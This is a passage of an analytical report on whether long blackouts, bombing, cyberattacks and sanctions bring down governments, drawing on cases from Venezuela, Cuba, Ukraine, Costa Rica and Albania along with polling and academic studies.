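How long each government took to fall is more useful for thinking about attacks. Only Lebanon's cabinet fell within a week, after an explosion that killed more than 200 people. Madagascar's president left 17 days after the first mass protest, and Bulgaria's prime minister resigned a little over three weeks after the first marches. Serbia's prime minister resigned 88 days after the canopy collapsed, and Kyrgyzstan's president fled 96 days after the tariff rise. In those four countries, the cuts or bills continued in the meantime, or new violence kept people angry. By contrast, most outages caused by hackers have ended within hours.

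## Why did other governments survive long outages?

Power failures in Venezuela and Cuba have been far larger than those in Madagascar, and neither country's government fell because of them. In March 2019 almost all of Venezuela lost power for days, while dozens of countries refused to recognise Nicolás Maduro as president. Cuba's entire grid has collapsed more than ten times since October 2024, and its president is still in office.

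### Venezuela, March 2019

On 7 March 2019 a fire reached high-voltage lines that carry electricity from the Guri dam, Venezuela's main power source, to the cities of the north and west. The blackout that followed lasted five days, and much of the country lost power again from 25 to 29 March. If all 28 million Venezuelans had lacked power for all five days, the first blackout would have totaled 140 million person-days, more than twice the total for North America in 2003. The real figure is lower because some areas got power back sooner. Looters attacked hundreds of shops in Maracaibo, the largest city in the west.

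Maduro was already in serious trouble. The economy had shrunk by more than 70% since 2013, and the opposition had boycotted the 2018 election as unfair. When his term ended in January 2019, the opposition-led legislature argued that the country had no legal president. Its speaker, Juan Guaidó, took an oath as interim president on 23 January, and the United States and most European Union countries recognised him. On the prediction market PredictIt, the chance that Maduro would last the year fell from 80% on 10 January to 35% by the end of the month.

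On 30 April some soldiers and police officers joined Guaidó in an attempted uprising, but most of the armed forces ignored it. The protests then faded, and Maduro was still president at the end of the year.

### A theory of whom to protect

The most detailed study of how the government handled the blackouts is *Autocrats in crisis mode* (2025) by Morales-Arilla, an economist at the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico. It starts with a ruler who is short of money and must choose between helping his supporters, to keep them loyal, and helping his opponents, because they are the most likely to protest.

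In his model, both groups suffer the same economic shock, but only the opponents also have a political grievance. A group protests if this sum is above zero:

$$Z + T - A - \kappa$$

Here *Z* is the size of the shock, *T* is the political grievance (zero for supporters), *A* is the help the group gets from the ruler and κ is the punishment it expects. If both groups protest, each suffers only half the punishment, so each has more reason to protest if the other does. The ruler falls if both groups protest, stays in power if neither does, and falls with a fixed probability if only one does.

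The ruler must therefore keep at least one group at home. Supporters always cost less to keep there, because he does not have to compensate them for a political grievance. He then has to decide whether to pay to keep opponents at home too.

Suppose, for illustration, he normally collects 17 units of income, the opponents' grievance is worth 3, and a protest by opponents alone would remove him 10% of the time. Repression costs him κ²/8. With these values, the cheapest ways to keep people at home cost the following.

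| Size of shock | Income left | Cost of keeping both groups at home | Cost of keeping only supporters at home | Saving from ignoring opponents | Expected loss from a 10% risk of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 14 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

After the smaller shock, the leader keeps both his supporters and his opponents from protesting, and gives all the help to the opponents. After the larger one, his office is worth less to him, so he helps only his supporters and uses force against the opponents' protests. The model predicts that leaders favour their supporters in severe crises and that only the opposition protests.

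The model leaves out the army. In the model, the chance of removal does not depend on how angry the opponents are or what the soldiers think, whereas in Madagascar it depended mostly on one army unit.

### Who lost power in April 2019

On 30 March 2019 the Venezuelan government published a schedule of power cuts for April that exempted Caracas, the capital, and some other areas. The Venezuelan news outlet Prodavinci collected the schedule for each parish, the smallest administrative unit, and Morales-Arilla used it to test the prediction on 1,076 parishes outside the capital.

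He measured how badly the first blackout hit each parish by how much the parish darkened in night-time satellite images. He measured support by the share of the vote that Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, won in his last election, in 2012. A parish at the end of a weak line may lose power for purely technical reasons, so he compared parishes with similar positions on the grid, based on their nearest substation and their distance from it and from the Guri dam. His weekly protest counts came from a Venezuelan monitoring group, and his data on deaths from repression came from ACLED.

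His published coefficients imply the following effects of a blackout that was worse than average by one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ). Low and high support mean one standard deviation below and above average.

| Outcome | Low support | Average support | High support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exemption from rationing | −7.7 points | −4.3 points | −0.8 points |
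| Night-time light afterwards | −3.4% | −2.0% | −0.5% |
| Protests per municipality per week | +1.0 | +0.15 | −0.7 |
| Deaths from repression per municipality per month | +0.21 | +0.02 | −0.17 |

Among parishes hit hard by the blackout, those that had voted for Chávez were largely spared rationing, while those that had voted against him were more likely to face it. The timing also fits, since the difference in light between loyal and opposition areas appeared only in April, once rationing began. The difference in protests began about four weeks after the blackout and lasted until shortly after the failed uprising.

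The evidence of favouritism in rationing is fairly strong. The result held when Morales-Arilla accounted for army barracks and oil wells, which might explain why some areas kept their power, and when he measured support across three elections instead of one. But it depends on the adjustment for the grid. Without that adjustment, support for Chávez had no clear effect on which areas escaped rationing.

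The protest figures are less reliable. The difference between loyal and opposition areas is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard. The right-hand column also seems to show that worse blackouts made loyal areas calmer, probably because the method assumes that the effect changes by the same amount with each step in support.

The study also cannot show that favouritism kept Maduro in office. Loyal areas may have stayed quiet for other reasons, such as dependence on government food parcels, and Maduro might have survived equal rationing as long as the army stood by him. Protests and killings increased in opposition areas after the schedule came out, so rationing did not calm the country, though it may have limited where people protested.

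Morales-Arilla argues that autocracy explains the favouritism, and he compares the blackouts with the floods of December 1999, which killed about 20,000 people in the coastal state of Vargas. Chávez was then an elected president less than a year into his term. Flooded areas lost about 8% of their night-time light whether or not they had voted for him, and his reconstruction plans did not favour his supporters. But Venezuela was richer in 1999, and the disaster was local. Chávez was also popular, so he may not have needed to choose whom to protect.

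In unusually dry years in sub-Saharan Africa, leaders' home regions became about 14% brighter relative to other regions, but only under dictatorships. Protest also fell in the home regions relative to others. Morales-Arilla acknowledges that unrest may have made the other regions darker, so the gap does not prove that governments were sending help to leaders' home regions.

### How Maduro eventually left

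Maduro stayed in power for almost seven years after the blackouts, although western Venezuela still had power cuts. In July 2024 he claimed victory in an election he had lost by more than two to one, according to the opposition's copies of the tally sheets. The police arrested about 2,000 people during the protests that followed, and the army again stayed loyal to him.

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. The blackout that the United States caused that night helped the raid, but outages did not visibly contribute to his loss of support at home.

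### Cuba since July 2021

Cuba's largest protests in decades began on 11 July 2021 in San Antonio de los Baños, a town near Havana where people were angry about long power cuts. Others watched live on their phones, and protests spread to dozens of towns that day. Food and medicine were scarce, and Covid-19 was near its peak. President Miguel Díaz-Canel called his supporters onto the streets to confront the protesters. The police shot one man dead and arrested more than 1,000 people. The state telephone monopoly briefly cut off the internet and then restricted messaging apps for several days. The protests ended within about two days.

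The electricity supply then got much worse. Cuba's oil-fired power plants are mostly more than 40 years old, and the government had little money to repair them. Venezuela, which had supplied cheap oil for two decades, was sending less and less. The national grid collapsed completely in October 2024 and four more times by September 2025.

In January 2026 the United States cut off most of Cuba's remaining fuel. It aimed to force a change in the country's political system, according to the Associated Press report *Cuba hit with another blackout* (Rodriguez, 2026). The restrictions also keep out spare parts. Only one large shipment of crude oil, about 100,000 tonnes from Russia, arrived between January and mid-September, according to Xinhua's *Cuba suffers another nationwide blackout* (2026). Cuba normally uses that much oil in about a week.

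Cuba's grid had collapsed at least six times in 2026 by 18 September, according to the Associated Press. Mendoza (2026) counted eight collapses in *Power Restoration Efforts Progress After Cuba's Electrical System Collapse*. Mendoza writes for CubaHeadlines, a news site hostile to the government, but a count of eight is consistent with the Associated Press's minimum of six. Even when the grid is working, Cubans regularly go more than 30 hours without power.

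Cuba's government has survived power shortages that, by a rough estimate, add up to as many person-days without electricity as GovAI's $100 billion scenario. If four in ten of Cuba's roughly ten million people had no power at any given moment, the country would lose four million person-days of electricity every day and pass the scenario's 700 million in under six months. The two are not equivalent, because a shortage that rotates between neighbourhoods does less damage than one unbroken week without power.

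#### The protests of 2026

Cuba's grid went down on Monday 6 July for the third time that year, according to CBS News' *Cuba slowly getting power back after third nationwide blackout in 6 months* (2026). On Tuesday evening, people in several parts of Havana banged pots and shouted "turn on the lights". A Reuters report published by CNA, *Protests break out in Havana as Cuba struggles to restore electricity* (2026), called the protests scattered. Another nationwide blackout followed within the week, and engineers needed more than 24 hours to reconnect the country, according to Jamaica Observer's *Cuba restores its electrical grid after blackout* (2026).

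Supply had not recovered by the autumn. On 25 October, when the country was already short of more than 1,700 megawatts, a line failure cut off two eastern provinces (The Rio Times, *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces*, 2026). On 13 November the grid had only 900 megawatts to meet a demand of 2,142, and it collapsed that day and again early the next morning (Salinas, *Residents of Calabazar, Boyeros Take to Streets After Prolonged Power Outage*, CubaHeadlines, 2026).

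Salinas also describes a protest that weekend in Calabazar, in the Havana municipality of Boyeros, where people had been without power for more than a week. Protesters set fire to a bridge, and the electricity reportedly came back soon after. Communist Party officials and Interior Ministry forces then arrived. The account relies on videos that one person posted on X, so the order of events is uncertain.

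Protests continued into December, and on the first of the month a crowd gathered outside the municipal government in Palma Soriano, in eastern Cuba, to demand electricity (Navarro, *Power Outage Sparks Protest Outside Municipal Government in Palma Soriano*, 2026). Five days later, Díaz-Canel was still president and head of the Communist Party when he received a delegation of Colombian members of congress (Cubadebate, state media, *Recibió Díaz-Canel delegación de congresistas colombianos*, 2026). He had led Cuba through the July 2021 protests, every grid collapse since 2024 and eleven months of the fuel blockade.

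### How rulers survive shortages

#### Choosing who gets power

Venezuela's rationing schedule is the best evidence that rulers direct shortages away from people they need. For years, Cuba similarly gave Havana shorter cuts than the provinces. The large protests over electricity and food in March 2024 started in Santiago de Cuba, at the other end of the island from Havana.

A government can protect some areas from outages only while it has enough power to supply them. By 2026 Cuba's shortage was so severe that parts of Havana were also going without electricity for days. A hacker who blacked out an entire country would likewise take away the ruler's choice of who gets power at first, but the ruler would regain it as engineers restored one area at a time.

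#### Giving way quickly and locally

In Santiago in March 2024, power came back and trucks delivered rice on the day of the protest, according to residents. The November 2026 protest in Calabazar reportedly ended the same way. Restoring power to a neighbourhood of 20,000 people takes only about four megawatts at the level of demand on 13 November, or half of one per cent of what the grid had available.

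The government can reconnect protesting neighbourhoods only if protests are few and scattered. If 100 neighbourhoods of that size protested on the same night, reconnecting them all would take nearly half the country's electricity supply, and other areas would lose power. Madagascar's President Rajoelina faced protests in several cities at once, and dismissing ministers did not restore the water supply.

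Concessions also tend not to last. Salinas lists earlier unrest in Boyeros in July, September and October 2026. In July, people in Calabazar seized two electricity workers whom they accused of selling the neighbourhood's power. In October, people blocked a main road after three days without electricity. If setting fire to a bridge gets the power restored, other neighbourhoods have a reason to do the same. Restoring power may also come too late to end a protest. In central Havana on 7 July, dozens of people kept protesting after the lights came on, chanting that they wanted freedom, not electricity, according to James Rodriguez's CubaHeadlines report *Residents Demand Freedom Amid Power Outages with Protests in Central Havana* (2026).

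Not every visible response is a concession. Díaz-Canel inspected waterworks in Boyeros on 2 December, less than three weeks after the bridge fire, but Cubadebate's *Díaz-Canel chequea en Boyeros obras para mejorar el abasto de agua* (2026) presented the visit as part of a weekly check on Havana's water supply.

#### Arrests

After the July 2021 protests, Cuban prosecutors charged 790 people, and courts sentenced some to as long as 25 years in prison. Activists called for a peaceful march on 15 November 2021. The government banned it, police and government supporters kept the organisers in their homes, and almost nobody marched. The best-known organiser, the playwright Yunior García, left for Spain within days. The contrast with July is good evidence that arrests can stop a protest when the police know its date and leaders in advance.

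They have been much less effective against unplanned protests outside people's homes. The Cuban Observatory of Conflicts, a monitoring group critical of the government, recorded 1,311 protests in May 2026 and 542 in October. Cubalex, a legal aid group, reported 766 protests and a 48% rise in repressive incidents in the first half of the year. The groups evidently count different things, since the Observatory recorded more protests in May alone than Cubalex did in six months. By the Observatory's count, protests fell by more than half between May and October, although electricity remained scarce. Fear and exhaustion may each explain some of the fall, but it may also simply reflect an unusually restless May.

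#### Letting people leave

Emigration may have helped the governments of Venezuela and Cuba survive. More than 16% of Venezuela's population had left by 2019. Cuba's official population fell from about 11.1 million in 2021 to under 9.8 million at the end of 2024, mostly because of emigration. Many emigrants were young adults, who might otherwise have protested. Emigrants also send money home, which helps relatives cope with shortages.

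Cuba's government has deliberately used emigration to ease unrest. In August 1994, after blackouts and shortages led to a riot on the Havana seafront, Fidel Castro told the coastguard to stop preventing people from leaving. More than 30,000 people set out on rafts and small boats within weeks, and the unrest did not spread.

That does not prove that emigration prevented an uprising. Albert Hirschman, the economist who developed the idea that people leave instead of protesting, later found that in East Germany in 1989 the sight of thousands leaving encouraged those who stayed to protest, and the regime collapsed. Cubans now have fewer ways to leave, because the United States has closed most of the legal and overland routes they used after 2021. If emigration did protect the government, that protection has weakened while shortages have worsened.

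#### Controlling communications

Live video spread Cuba's protests in July 2021, and they stopped soon after the government restricted the internet. But the police were making mass arrests at the same time, so nobody can separate the two effects. In Africa, Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei found that mobile phone coverage led to more protest during economic downturns. But cutting people off can backfire. Navid Hassanpour found that Egypt's shutdown of the internet and phones in January 2011 spread protest from one central square to many neighbourhoods, as people went outside to learn what was happening.

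A long blackout eventually cuts off mobile service, once the batteries at phone masts run down. Venezuela's government could have used power rationing to do this deliberately, but Morales-Arilla found no sign that it did. The favouritism in its rationing schedule was no stronger in places with good mobile coverage.

#### Keeping the armed forces

In Venezuela, a general ran the state oil company in 2019 and officers controlled much of the food distribution, which gave many commanders more to lose than their salaries. Guaidó offered an amnesty to officers who changed sides. About 1,000 soldiers and police crossed into Colombia that year, but most were junior, and they left one by one. Madagascar's CAPSAT, by contrast, changed sides as a unit under its own commander.

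The Cuban armed forces own a conglomerate, GAESA, that controls hotels, shops, ports and much of the trade in foreign currency. No army or police unit refused orders in July 2021. This fits the idea that soldiers protect a regime that pays them, but many other armies have obeyed similar orders without owning a conglomerate like GAESA. A better test would be whether soldiers still obey when the money runs out. The fuel blockade may provide that test, because it also hurts the hotels.

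The blackouts may also be affecting soldiers' families. Marquez (2026), in *Protests Erupt in La Hata, Guanabacoa as Residents Rally Against Power Outage*, reports that people living in military housing joined a protest in Havana's Guanabacoa district on 7 July 2026. The CubaHeadlines report relies on a single audio clip, and banging pots in the street falls far short of mutiny.

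## Whom do people blame when an enemy caused the failure?

In countries that enemies have bombed or hacked, people have mostly blamed the enemy for the damage, and their own officials for poor preparation, slow repairs and theft. Cubans and Venezuelans, by contrast, could reasonably blame their own rulers for blackouts, since both governments had let their power systems decay. An enemy attack gives people somebody else to blame, and leaders often gain support when a foreign power attacks or threatens their country, which political scientists call a rally effect. But an attack can also make people ask why their government left the country so exposed.

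### Bombing and revolt

For about a century, some air force planners have hoped that bombing would make civilians miserable enough to turn on their rulers. The best-known test of this idea is Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996), which covers more than thirty air campaigns. Pape distinguishes punishment, which hurts civilians to make their government give in, from denial, which wrecks the government's plan for winning the war. He concludes that denial sometimes works and punishment very rarely does.

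Some of these campaigns included attacks on electricity. In June 1952 American aircraft bombed North Korea's hydroelectric plants and cut the country's power supply by about 90%, but Kim Il-sung ruled for another 42 years. In the Second World War, bombing killed at least 300,000 German civilians and burned down much of urban Japan, but neither population rose up. Pape argues that Japan surrendered because its army could no longer hope to stop an invasion.

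Pape's explanation is partly that nationalism makes people who are bombed angrier with the bomber than with their rulers. Governments can also reduce the harm by rationing supplies and evacuating cities. Exhaustion probably matters too.

Iraq is an awkward case because a revolt did follow an enemy's attack on the power supply. In 1991 an American-led coalition destroyed most of the country's generating capacity in six weeks, and within days of the ceasefire rebels had seized cities in most provinces. But the revolt in the south began among soldiers retreating from Kuwait, so the army's defeat seems a likelier trigger than the loss of electricity. Saddam Hussein's remaining troops crushed the rebels, and he stayed in power until 2003.

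Serbia in 1999 is harder for Pape to explain. NATO bombed the country for 78 days, and in May it used graphite filaments to short-circuit the grid and cut power to about 70% of the population. President Slobodan Milošević gave up Kosovo in June. He lost office 16 months later, after he tried to steal an election and crowds stormed the parliament while the police stood aside. By then Serbs had lost several wars and ten years of income, so the blackouts could only have been a small part of their grievances.

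Pape's critics mostly argue about whether bombing makes governments change their policies. According to War on the Rocks, John Warden, a planner of the 1991 air campaign, thought Pape undervalued attacks on leaders, and Barry Watts thought Pape's account of war was too mechanical. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman used Kosovo to argue that air power works in combination with other pressures, and that people who look for its separate effect will miss this.

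*Does punishment work?* raises an objection that matters more here, that studies of famous bombing campaigns look only at wars in which punishment was likely to fail. A government that expects to fall if its cities lose electricity may give in before the first raid, so these studies would leave it out. The governments that were bombed may therefore be unusually secure, and their survival is less evidence of how weak governments would fare.

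### Ukraine since October 2022

Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power system, which began on 10 October 2022, is by far the longest test of what deliberate blackouts do to a government. That November the outages lasted from several hours to a few days, and nuclear plants and trains stopped, according to *Surviving the winter* (2022), by OSW, a Polish research centre. OSW reported, citing government statements, that every thermal and hydroelectric plant had been damaged by December. By mid-2024 Ukraine had lost roughly two-thirds of its pre-war generating capacity to destruction, damage or occupation.

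The winter of 2025–26 was the worst so far. Russian strikes destroyed substations that feed Kyiv, and an energy expert quoted by Euromaidan Press expected the city to have four to six hours of electricity a day in February. In a survey that month, 51% of Ukrainians reported emotional exhaustion, more than at the start of the invasion (Markova, 2026, *Winter without electricity exhausted Ukrainians more than start of full-scale war*).

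Russia's strikes on Ukraine's energy sector intensified again this autumn. Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 1,000 between September and late November, according to ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026). In mid-November, almost 700,000 families had no power and only a third of the country's transformers were shielded against strikes, Mukhina (2026) writes in *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*.

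Scheduled or emergency power cuts were in force in Ukraine for around 2,000 hours in 2024. If the typical household lost power for only a third of that time, about 28 days, then 30 million people lost more than 800 million person-days of electricity. That is far more than hackers have ever caused, including in their 2015 attack on the same grid. GovAI's $100 billion scenario involves 700 million person-days, but within a single week.

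#### Who gets the blame in Ukraine

Most Ukrainians blame the power cuts mainly on Russia, but a large minority blame their own government. Between 26 November and 29 December 2025, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) asked 1,001 people to pick the one main reason for the cuts. Of these, 54% chose Russian shelling, 31% the Ukrainian government's failure to prepare, and 7% weak Western support, according to 112.ua's *Survey by KMIS* (2026).

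Survey answers change when respondents can name several culprits. In February 2026, 78.7% blamed Russian troops, 46.5% local authorities and 17.4% the president and government, according to the Kyiv Security Forum's *Three-quarters of Ukrainian citizens have problems with electricity supply and heating* (2026). In December 2022, only 13.6% blamed local authorities and 12.7% the president and government.

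After three years of strikes, people still blamed Russia, but many more also blamed the officials responsible for repairs and heating. The national government lost much less support. One reason may be that it could shift blame to local officials, as when President Volodymyr Zelensky publicly criticised the mayor of Kyiv for preparing badly. Abbott similarly criticised the Texas grid operator after the 2021 storm.

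Some people also doubted that Russia was the main cause. In a September 2024 poll for the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group, 57.7% named Russian attacks as the main reason for the cuts, and more than a third believed that officials were exporting the electricity, creating shortages to raise prices, or using the cuts to remind people of the war.

#### Trust in the president

KIIS has polled Ukrainians throughout the war on whether they trust Zelensky, and the results have been only loosely connected to the state of the power supply.

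| Survey | Power supply | Politics at the time | Trust Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | First winter of strikes | Recapture of Kherson | 84% |
| December 2023 | Few cuts | Failed counteroffensive | 77% |
| February 2024 | Few cuts | Dismissal of the army chief | 64% |
| December 2024 | Heavy cuts for much of the year | Losses in the east | 52% |
| May 2025 | Few cuts | Open quarrel with President Trump | 74% |
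| 26–30 November 2025 | Daily cuts | Energy corruption scandal | 49% |
| 1–13 December 2025 | Daily cuts | Chief of staff gone, US pressure over peace terms | 63% |
| March 2026 | End of the hardest winter | Peace talks | 62% |
| August–September 2026 | Before the large autumn cuts | New corruption investigation | 54% |
| 16–25 October 2026 | Large cuts begin | US pressure to stop striking refineries | 62% |

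Trust in Zelenskyy fell 13 points in the two months before February 2024, when the power was mostly on, and kept falling through that year's heavy power cuts, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Trust in Zelenskyy declined throughout 2024 but remains positive overall, poll reveals* (2025). The decline during 2024 fits the idea that outages hurt him, but the war was also going badly. Trust stood at 62% after the hardest winter and fell to 54% by September, as Бондаренко (2026) reports in *С 62% до 54%*.

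The October 2026 figures show how fast a rally can start. Among people interviewed on 8 and 9 October, just before the United States and Russia agreed on a "diesel deal" and Washington pressed Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries, 43% trusted Zelensky. Among those interviewed over the following week, 57% did (Grushetskyi 2026, *Dynamics of trust in President V. Zelenskyy*). Grushetskyi, who runs KIIS, warns that trust often looks a little lower in the first days of a survey, and only 274 people answered in those two days. He still thinks most of the jump was a rally, and he notes that the 2025 rally was smaller and shorter than the one in 2022.

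Wartime polls probably overstate trust in the president. They leave out occupied areas and Ukrainians who fled abroad, and some respondents may not speak frankly. According to OSW, adjusting for such reticence in one KIIS survey lowered trust from 61% to 53%. A similar adjustment would lower all the figures in the table but would not obviously change the order of the highs and lows.

#### Readiness to keep fighting

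Russia's strikes are also meant to make Ukrainians accept its terms. In October 2026, 76% of respondents told KIIS that Ukraine should continue armed resistance even if Russia left people without electricity, heat and sewage in winter, almost the same share as in the August–September survey. In the government-held east, closest to the front, the share fell from 68% to 58% between the two surveys, and 24% wanted to comply with Russia's demands. Grushetskyi (2026), in *Russian strikes on Ukraine, Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries*, cautions that regional samples are too small for such changes to be reliable.

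The share of Ukrainians ready to endure the war for as long as necessary has since fallen, from 62% or 63% in October to 55% by 2 December. Grushetskyi (2026), in *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace*, mentions cold and power cuts as one possible cause, along with attacks on civilians and events abroad. Most of those who left that group moved to "don't know", and the share who wanted the war over within months rose only from 21% to 24%.

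Ukrainians cannot express any of this by voting, because martial law forbids elections. Only 9% wanted an election during the fighting, according to Babel's *KIIS poll*. A late November 2026 poll suggested that Zelensky would win the first round of an election but that a potential rival was more trusted, according to Jutarnji list's *Objavljeni rezultati velike ankete u Ukrajini* (2026). Zelensky's survival in office so far therefore shows that the army stayed loyal and that nobody organised an uprising, but not how people would have voted.

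#### The energy corruption scandal

In November 2025 Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau accused a group of officials and businessmen of taking kickbacks of 10% to 15% from contractors of the state nuclear power company, worth about $100 million. One suspect, Timur Mindich, a former business partner of President Zelensky, left the country hours before the raids. Parliament dismissed two ministers. On 28 November investigators searched the home of Andriy Yermak, Zelensky's powerful chief of staff, and he resigned the same day, according to OSW's *Hell has frozen over* (2025).

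This is a useful test because Ukrainians had long power cuts before, during and for months after the scandal. Trust in Zelensky fell by about ten points once the allegations came out, according to RBC-Ukraine's *New poll shows how Ukrainians' trust in Zelenskyy changes* (2026), and recovered in December while the cuts went on. The scandal seems to have reduced trust in him more in a few weeks than the power cuts had.

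The test has flaws. Ukrainska Pravda's *Zelenskyy trusted by over 60% of Ukrainians* (2025) shows that the low point of 49% comes from five days of interviews in a survey of 547 people, so it could easily be several points off. The scandal was also about energy, and people without power may have been angrier about it than they would have been about theft from a road fund. Yermak's resignation and American pressure over a peace plan came at almost the same time, so either could explain the recovery.

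Ukrainians have protested in larger numbers over their own government's actions than over power cuts. In July 2025 parliament passed a law that put the anti-corruption agencies under the prosecutor general's control. Thousands of people demonstrated in Kyiv and other cities, and parliament reversed the law nine days later. Power cuts have led only to scattered local protests, such as road blockades in Odesa.

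Corruption has remained Zelensky's weak point. In September 2026, during a new investigation that implicated senior officials in the president's office, KIIS found that 72% of Ukrainians held him personally responsible for corruption in his circle. According to the pollster, most people meant that he was politically responsible, not that he had taken part in the crime (Lrytas, *Apklausoje*, 2026).

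### Do cyberattacks reduce trust?

People might blame their government more for a cyberattack than for a bombing, because a missile leaves physical evidence that can identify the attacker, while a hacked system just stops working. Political scientists have tested this mainly by showing people news reports of attacks or by surveying them after real ones.

*The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks*, an essay by Shandler, Dor and Canetti (2022), argues that attacks reduce public trust in government and make people readier to give up civil liberties. Shandler and Canetti are more cautious in *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust*, written with Matzkin, which reports experiments on attacks on critical infrastructure with 607 Americans, 594 Britons and 627 Israelis. It calls the usual fear of lost trust an untested assumption and stresses that the erosion is limited.

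Experiments of this size can reliably detect only large effects. Even if each national sample were split into only two groups of about 300, trust would have to differ by roughly 11 percentage points between them for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A loss of trust as large as Zelensky's after the corruption scandal could be missed in any one country.

The best-known real case is the ransomware attack on Düsseldorf University Hospital in September 2020. The attackers disabled 30 servers, and the hospital cancelled hundreds of operations and turned ambulances away. According to *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, a case summary by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), a woman with an aortic aneurysm had to go to a more distant hospital, and she died. Prosecutors later decided they could not prove the delay had killed her.

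Gomez and Shandler, in *Trust at Risk*, surveyed 707 Germans after the attack. People who live near a bombing usually react more strongly than those far away, and they wanted to know whether this holds when an attack has no physical centre. They traced the loss of trust to dread, the feeling that worse harm is coming and can't be controlled. They also argue that people regain trust when officials explain how limited an attack was.

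The survey has no measurement from before the attack, so it compares people who differ in many other ways. Dor, Shandler and colleagues, in *Fear over facts*, happened to survey Israelis just before hackers attacked a hospital there, so they could question the same people again. Those who already saw cyberattacks as threatening felt significantly more threatened afterwards. An attack therefore seems to strengthen opinions people already hold, which would make it more dangerous for a government that many people already think incompetent.

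People direct some of their anger at the attacker. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed 2,028 people television reports of cyber and conventional attacks and found strong support for military retaliation only when the cyberattack killed people. But a non-lethal attack can still do political damage near an election. *Cyberattacks Shake Voters' Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party* (Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 3,000 Americans saw news of cyberattacks before the 2024 election. Even attacks on unrelated infrastructure reduced their confidence in the election.

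None of these studies measured what people did. Someone who reports less trust after watching a two-minute video may not protest or vote differently, and their trust may recover by the next day.

### Three governments under cyberattack

#### Costa Rica, 2022

Costa Rica is the closest case to a direct test, because the attackers said they wanted the government to fall. In April 2022 Conti, a ransomware gang based in Russia, broke into the finance ministry and then more than two dozen other public bodies. Tax and customs systems were offline for about two months, and importers had to go back to paper forms. President Carlos Alvarado refused to pay a $10 million ransom. Rodrigo Chaves, who had won the election two weeks before the attack, succeeded him on 8 May and declared a national emergency the same day. Conti raised its demand to $20 million, announced that it meant to overthrow the government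 by cyberattack, and urged Costa Ricans to go out on the streets and demand that the government pay.

Costa Ricans did not rise up against their government after the Conti gang's ransomware attack in April 2022. Teachers protested, but over wages that the broken payroll system had failed to deliver. At the end of May another gang, Hive, attacked the public health service, and tens of thousands of patients lost appointments. President Rodrigo Chaves said the country was at war and blamed earlier governments for neglecting cyber defence. Polls later that year put his approval above 70%. He served his full term, and his chosen successor won the election of February 2026.

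Conti's threat may have been mostly for show. The gang was already breaking up after someone leaked its internal messages, and researchers at the security firm AdvIntel thought it wanted publicity to cover its exit. Electricity, water and phone services also kept working. So the case shows that two months without tax and customs systems did not endanger a stable democracy with a popular new president. A national blackout in a weaker country would be a much harder test.

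#### Albania, 2022

On 15 July 2022 hackers working for Iran attacked the Albanian government's computers with ransomware and data-wiping software. The government had recently moved about 95% of its public services online and closed many of its in-person counters, which left it unusually exposed. It shut down the main portal to contain the damage and restored most services within days. The attackers posed as Albanians angry that the government was sheltering an Iranian opposition group, and later leaked police files and officials' emails.

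Prime Minister Edi Rama cut off diplomatic relations with Iran on 7 September and gave its diplomats 24 hours to leave. Hackers disabled the border control system days later. Prosecutors pursued five government IT staff for failing to update and check the systems. Rama's party won most of the town halls in 2023, and he won a fourth term in 2025. As in Ukraine, the enemy was blamed for the attack, while people well below the head of government were held responsible for the weak defences.

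#### The Colonial Pipeline, 2021

The attack that ordinary Americans noticed most began on 7 May 2021, when a criminal gang called DarkSide locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the East Coast's fuel. The company shut its pipeline as a precaution, paid a $4.4 million ransom and restarted after six days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and in several southern states most petrol stations in the big cities ran dry.

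President Joe Biden's approval in Gallup's monthly polls was 57% in April, 54% in May and 56% in June, changes within ordinary polling noise. Republicans did blame him, but the pipeline was private, the FBI named the gang within three days, and the queues lasted only about a week. That is too short to show much about whom the public blames.

### Can outside pressure remove leaders?

The best evidence that foreigners can push a leader out by hurting a country's economy comes from sanctions. In *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, Marinov (2005) followed leaders in many countries over time and found that those under economic pressure were more likely to lose office. He argues that sanctions can work only if they threaten a leader's hold on office, because a leader who does not fear for his job has no reason to concede.

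His result conflicts with a view that goes back to Johan Galtung's work on Rhodesia in the 1960s. Galtung called the idea that economic pain leads to political collapse a "naive theory", because sanctions had drawn white Rhodesians closer to their government.

Sanctions are a poor natural experiment, however, because governments impose them on leaders they dislike, often during a crisis, and may choose targets who already look shaky. Licht (2015) allowed for such differences in risk before sanctions began, used better data on how leaders lost office, and found a much smaller effect. She concluded that "Sanctions rarely destabilize their targets." Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found that sanctions shortened the rule of personalist dictators, who often pay their supporters out of foreign aid and trade taxes, but that ruling parties and juntas turned to other revenue.

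Suppose that sanctions raise a leader's risk of removal by a quarter. The average risk of a regular exit would rise from 13% to about 16% a year, and the risk of an irregular one from 2.3% to 2.9%. Even a fairly large study could miss an effect of that size, and most leaders would still be in office after several years of sanctions.

Sanctions also differ from a cyberattack in ways that should make them more dangerous to a leader. They can last for years and drain the money that keeps a coalition together. The country imposing them can promise to stop if the leader goes. Before Serbia's election in 2000, the European Union told Serbs that it would lift sanctions if they chose a democratic government, so voters could see what they would gain by removing Milošević. Hackers who want to bring down a government could make the same kind of offer, as Conti did with its decryption keys, but few people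 would trust it, and a government with good backups would not need it.

### When nobody can tell an attack from a failure

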